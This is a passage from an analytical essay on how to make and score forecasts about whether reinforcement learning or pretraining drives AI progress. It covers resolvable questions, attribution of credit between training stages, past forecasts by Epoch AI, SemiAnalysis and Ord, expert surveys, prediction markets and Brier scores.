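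Rival forecasts are hard to check when the same result could support each of them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the current paradigm as pretraining followed by fine-tuning, including RL, after which the weights stay frozen. But it counts continual learning and training in interactive environments as "evolutions" of that paradigm. If agents begin to learn on the job in 2027, one person could credit the current paradigm, Dwarkesh Patel could credit continual learning, and Sutton could credit experience.

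### Five questions with a date and a rule

Narrower questions avoid much of this. Here are five, each with a deadline, a source of evidence and a rule about what doesn't count:

| Question | Evidence | What doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, will RL use more compute than pretraining in flagship models from at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google? | Developers' figures, or estimates by Epoch AI | Midtraining, supervised fine-tuning, and experiments before the final run |
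| By the end of 2027, will a developer show that ten times more RL on an unchanged base model adds at least 10 points on AutomationBench? | Scores for both versions in a technical report | A gain that needs more than twice as many tokens per task |
| At the end of 2027, will the top system on OSWorld 2.0 use explicit search? | The developer's description of the system | Reasoning within one response, or voting among finished attempts |
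| By the end of 2027, will one of those three companies sell an agent whose weights change with one customer's work? | Product documentation | Saved notes, or updates to a model that all customers share |
| By the end of 2028, will a model trained without human text match GPT-5.2 on GDPval? | A paper, and a test by someone outside the company | Learning from text that another language model wrote |

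The thresholds are judgment calls. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which leaves room for improvement. The token limit stops developers from raising the score simply by making the model think longer. The question about explicit search uses a computer-use test because AlphaProof has already shown that tree search works for formal proofs. RL's share of compute shows only how much compute developers devote to it, so the forecasts also require a measurement of what RL adds to an unchanged base model.

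OpenAI's GDPval has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's, and Kourabi and Patel report that GPT-5.2 tied or beat the professional about 71% of the time. A model that had never seen human text couldn't read the tasks, so its failure would be little evidence against Silver's approach, which isn't meant to compete on language. An easier version of the test could allow a billion tokens of text for learning the language, less than a ten-thousandth of what the largest K2-Horizon model used.

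A forecasting question also needs a rule for what happens if data are missing. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, a user asked in *End of pre-training era for language models* whether a frontier language model would "fine-tune for more FLOPs than it is pre-trained for" before 2026. (FLOPs are arithmetic operations.) No usable figures were available by the end of 2025. One commenter suggested that Grok 4 might qualify, but called xAI's chart "pretty weak evidence". In January 2026 the user who had posted the question reopened it until the end of the year, and planned to cancel it if the answer was still unclear then.

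Traders most recently put the chance at 37%. Because bets are returned if the question is cancelled, this is roughly their estimate of a "yes" if the figures are published, which may differ from the chance that it really happened. The question's definition of fine-tuning also includes supervised training and synthetic data, so a "yes" might result as much from imitation as from RL.

Even published details can leave a wide range of estimates. Epoch AI has put the RL in DeepSeek-R1 at about 20% of the compute that DeepSeek used to pretrain the base model, while Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's at 3.75%. These are different models, but the fivefold gap still makes a question about RL's share of compute harder to settle, especially as DeepSeek is one of the more open developers.

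Forecasts of total compute are easier to check. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* sets a threshold of 10²⁷ operations and a deadline of June 1, 2027. When the question opened, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known model, was half that. But a total doesn't show how a developer divided its compute.

### Splitting the credit when both stages improve

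Suppose a developer replaces both its base model and its RL, and the score on a test rises from 40 to 80. To find out what each change contributed, the developer would need all four of these results:

| | Old RL | New RL |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 40 | 58 |
| New base model | 52 | 80 |

If the developer changes the base model first, pretraining adds 12 points (40 to 52) and RL adds 28 (52 to 80). If it changes the RL first, RL adds 18 points (40 to 58) and pretraining adds 22 (58 to 80). RL therefore accounts for 70% of the gain in one order and 45% in the other, which is enough to change the answer to whether RL "drove" the advance.

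Averaging over both orders gives pretraining (12 + 22) / 2, or 17 points, and RL (28 + 18) / 2, or 23. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The two changes add a total of 30 points when made separately, and another 10 when made together. The average gives each stage half of that 10, which is a fair convention but doesn't show which stage was responsible.

The "old RL" result can also understate how useful the new base model is, because a stronger base model might already solve most of the old training problems, leaving GRPO little to reinforce. Adding midtraining as a third stage raises the number of results needed from four to eight, and the number of possible orders from two to six.

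Outsiders usually see only the 40 and the 80. The developer may never have produced the other two models, since each would require a training run and neither would be worth selling. Shen and colleagues could test 36 combinations in chess because their models were small. An independent group could run the same RL on two successive open base models, but it couldn't reproduce a laboratory's private tasks.

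Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* tries to estimate RL's contribution without the missing results. It fits a curve to the scores of older models at different amounts of pretraining compute. It then uses the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute would have been needed to match a reasoning model's score, and divides that by the amount used for the same model without reasoning training. If a model trained with 1 unit of compute scores 50%, its reasoning version scores 75%, and the curve reaches 75% at 9 units, then the reasoning training raised the score as much as a ninefold increase in pretraining compute would have.

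The figure for o1, compared with GPT-4o on a set of difficult science questions, was about ninefold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central figure of about 10. These figures are rough. Epoch AI assumed that Claude 3.7 was Claude 3.5 with reasoning training, and thought that o3 might have come from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. Kourabi and Patel reported that o3 came from GPT-4o.

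The choice of what to compare can change the result as much as the order does. Epoch AI divided Claude's gain about equally between training and longer thinking, while Ord credited most of it to longer thinking. They differ partly because Ord compared answers of the same length, whereas Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 with Claude 3.7 with its extended thinking switched off. Even then, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so Ord would credit longer answers with some of the gain that Epoch AI credited to training.

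### Forecasts that are old enough to judge

Several forecasts from 2025 now have at least a partial result. In May, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* examined how quickly reasoning training could grow. In June, Patel and Kourabi (2025) made a series of predictions in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* included a forecast about OpenAI's next flagship model. In October, Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that cheap growth in RL was nearly over.

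| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning training catches up with total training compute by 2026, and its growth then slows (Epoch AI) | Apparently right about the size at xAI, unknown at most other laboratories |
| Laboratories spend much more on RL (Patel and Kourabi) | Right |
| Anthropic updates Claude much more often (Patel and Kourabi) | Right |
| Models' task lengths outside coding double in less than seven months (Patel and Kourabi) | Impossible to score without an agreed measure |
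| GPT-6 uses more training compute than GPT-4.5 (Epoch AI) | Probably right, but OpenAI has published no total |
| After one more tenfold increase, RL is no longer cheap to scale (Ord) | Too strong for smaller developers, unknown for the largest |

Epoch AI's May forecast was conditional on RL compute continuing to grow tenfold every three to five months. OpenAI had used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, which came out four months earlier. R1's RL took about 6 × 10²³ operations, while the largest training runs took more than 10²⁶, about 170 times as many. At the forecast's growth rate, RL would close that gap in roughly 7 to 11 months, or a little longer because the largest runs were growing too. Growth in RL compute would then have to slow to that of training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year.

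Two months later, RL seemed to have caught up at xAI with Grok 4, but it probably remained a small share at Google and Alibaba. Nobody has published figures that show whether growth then slowed. Epoch AI also said that progress in reasoning models might slow after that point. Judging by 2026 results in mathematics, progress hasn't slowed so far, though better base models may be part of the reason.

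Ord's claim about cost is simple arithmetic, and it still holds. But he went too far in calling one more tenfold increase "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Composer 1.5 kept improving even after its RL had used more compute than its pretraining, and Xiaomi's gains from RL were still cheap. These models are much smaller than OpenAI's, though, and nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google knows how much RL those companies now use.

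The limit also rises as budgets grow. If total training compute increases fourfold a year, a developer can increase RL compute tenfold every 20 months without increasing RL's share of the total. Ord also worried, more broadly, that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. That looks wrong so far, since OpenAI's base models began to improve much faster in 2026, although better algorithms may explain some of the improvement.

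Patel and Kourabi expected Anthropic to release new Claude models more often, because a developer can continue RL after releasing a model. This prediction is easy to check by counting releases. Anthropic launched new models on four dates between August and November 2025, compared with two in the six months before the forecast. The count doesn't confirm their explanation, since a new version can also have a new base model.

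The forecast about GPT-6 also predicted both an increase in training compute and its cause. OpenAI gave the number of GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, but total training compute also depends on how long they ran. Epoch AI expected the increase to come once OpenAI had worked out how to scale post-training, whereas OpenAI also credited pretraining. A forecast that includes a cause should be scored separately on the outcome and the cause.

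### Relabelled successes, convenient tests and financial interests

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote that events had "affirmed our thesis" about RL. But in the same article they credited pretraining at other companies and predicted that OpenAI would progress even faster now that it had fixed its pretraining problems. That prediction has held up well, but its success is evidence for pretraining at least as much as for RL.

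Broad labels make forecasts harder to check. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) says that post-training compute now exceeds pretraining "at frontier labs", but its leading example is Composer 1.5, which Cursor built on an existing base model. The term "RL" can also be used broadly, as in Cursor's "targeted RL". Forecasters should list in advance what counts as RL, as search, and as neither.

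Choosing a test after the results are known can make either an optimistic or a pessimistic forecast look right. For Astra, an optimist could cite the huge gain on Terminal-Bench Science, and a pessimist could cite the negligible gain on LifeSciBench. Epoch AI found that reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks it examined. It also warned that benchmarks tend to favor tasks with clear answers, where reasoning models do best. Naming one test in advance prevents cherry-picking, but naming a fixed list is better because a single test can be unrepresentative.

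Many forecasters also have money at stake. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling RL environments and believed that Anthropic was working with more than a dozen of them. Scale AI, which has an interest in this market, reported a rapid shift toward RL, but its mix of work may have changed because its customers did. According to Kourabi and Patel, several laboratories mostly stopped using Scale AI after its deal with Meta. Among the skeptics, LeCun and Silver have each raised over a billion dollars for alternatives to today's language models.

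People with a stake in the outcome often know the most, so it is better to score their forecasts than to ignore them. In January 2025, Amodei, who ran a company that stood to benefit, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL. He wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for "huge gains", and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions. He was right about the direction of spending.

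### What surveys and forecasting markets add

Surveys of experts are weaker evidence about RL than their headlines suggest. Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that in a survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up" current AI approaches would lead to AGI. But reasoning models already existed, so some respondents could have counted more RL as scaling up a current approach while others counted it as something new.

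The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that over 60% of the same respondents thought human-like reasoning would need a large symbolic component, one that works with explicit rules and logic. Some researchers would count AlphaGo's tree search as symbolic. On that generous reading, the survey slightly supports Hassabis.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes its spring 2026 survey, which defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a person. The institute asked for the chance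 that more than half of its panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, instead of trying to measure these criteria directly. The median expert said 80% and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, which is closer to the dispute about RL, but left the answers out of its published highlights.

The panel's short-term forecasts have tended to be too cautious. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved just five, and earlier models had solved three between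 them.

METR measures the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In the spring survey, the experts' median forecast for this length by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament.

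Forecasts about AGI itself have no such record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this the most important limitation of expert surveys. It also warns that these surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI, and that different wordings of a question can produce very different answers.

Some forecasts concern quantities that are too vague to measure directly, such as effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with how well developers use it. In a survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI research would make effective compute grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. The survey relied on an imagined panel of experts who would compare the models' economic value. This captures RL's contribution better than judging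 models by how well they predict text, as earlier work had, because that method misses improvements from reasoning training. However, checking the forecasts would require someone to assemble the panel.

Forecasting markets have fewer participants and often looser rules. Manifold's *Will we get rational reinforcement learning before 2027?* is about models that reason explicitly about how to update their own weights. It resolves "yes" if such a model with state-of-the-art performance is more than 50% likely to exist, even if only inside a laboratory. Twelve traders put the chance at 36%, but they also had to predict how the question's author would judge secret models.

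### Scoring a probability

A forecaster who gives a probability can be partly right, and the Brier score measures how close the probability came. For a single question it is

(p − o)²

where *p* is the probability given in advance and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a supporter of RL gives an 80% chance that RL will use more compute than pretraining in two flagship models by the end of 2027, and a skeptic gives 30%:

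| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and says so can expect a score of 0.21. If they say 100% instead, they can expect a worse score of 0.30.

One question can't show who has better judgment, because even a good forecaster's 70% predictions fail about 30% of the time. If the true chance is 70%, someone who says 70% beats someone who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 per question, and that lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. If the forecasts are 80% and 30%, and the true chance is 80%, about ten questions are enough. A short list can therefore be useful if it concentrates on points where supporters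 and skeptics of RL strongly disagree. In practice it would need to be somewhat longer, because several answers may depend on the same few models.

### Forecasts still open

Some of the most important predictions have no result yet:

| Forecast | Due | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI depends on combining Gemini's world models with AlphaGo's search and planning, and with specialized tools (Hassabis) | No date | An AGI, by his own definition, with no separate search or planning program |
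| AlphaGo's and AlphaZero's ideas account for many advances (Hassabis, April 2026) | "The next few years", perhaps the end of 2029 | Major advances by then that come mostly from pretraining or new architectures |
| "Extremely strong evidence" for learning without human data (Silver) | About October 2027 | No result, or only a result in games with exact rules and scores |
| Models improve mainly through use (Dwarkesh Patel) | End of 2027 | Most improvement still arrives in new versions trained before release |
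| Much better continual learning (Sutton) | About 2028 | Large networks that still lose old skills after months of small updates |
| RL can't feasibly provide a gain as large as a new GPT generation (Ord) | The foreseeable future | Such a gain on an unchanged base model from, say, a thousandfold increase in RL |

The failure of one forecast wouldn't prove a rival right. Silver could have no results by the end of 2027 and language models might still not have learned to run a business. RL could still be responsible for most of the progress even if Hassabis's tree search never returns.

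Hassabis could make his forecast much easier to score by giving a probability that a flagship Gemini model will use MCTS by a certain date. DeepMind would have to disclose whether it did. Dwarkesh Patel's forecast already has a date, and a laboratory could test it directly by freezing one copy of a model for six months while another copy learns from its users. The laboratory could then give the same new tasks to both copies and to the next version trained in the ordinary way. If the copy that learned from users improved on the frozen copy by less than the new version did, training before release would still be the main source of improvement.
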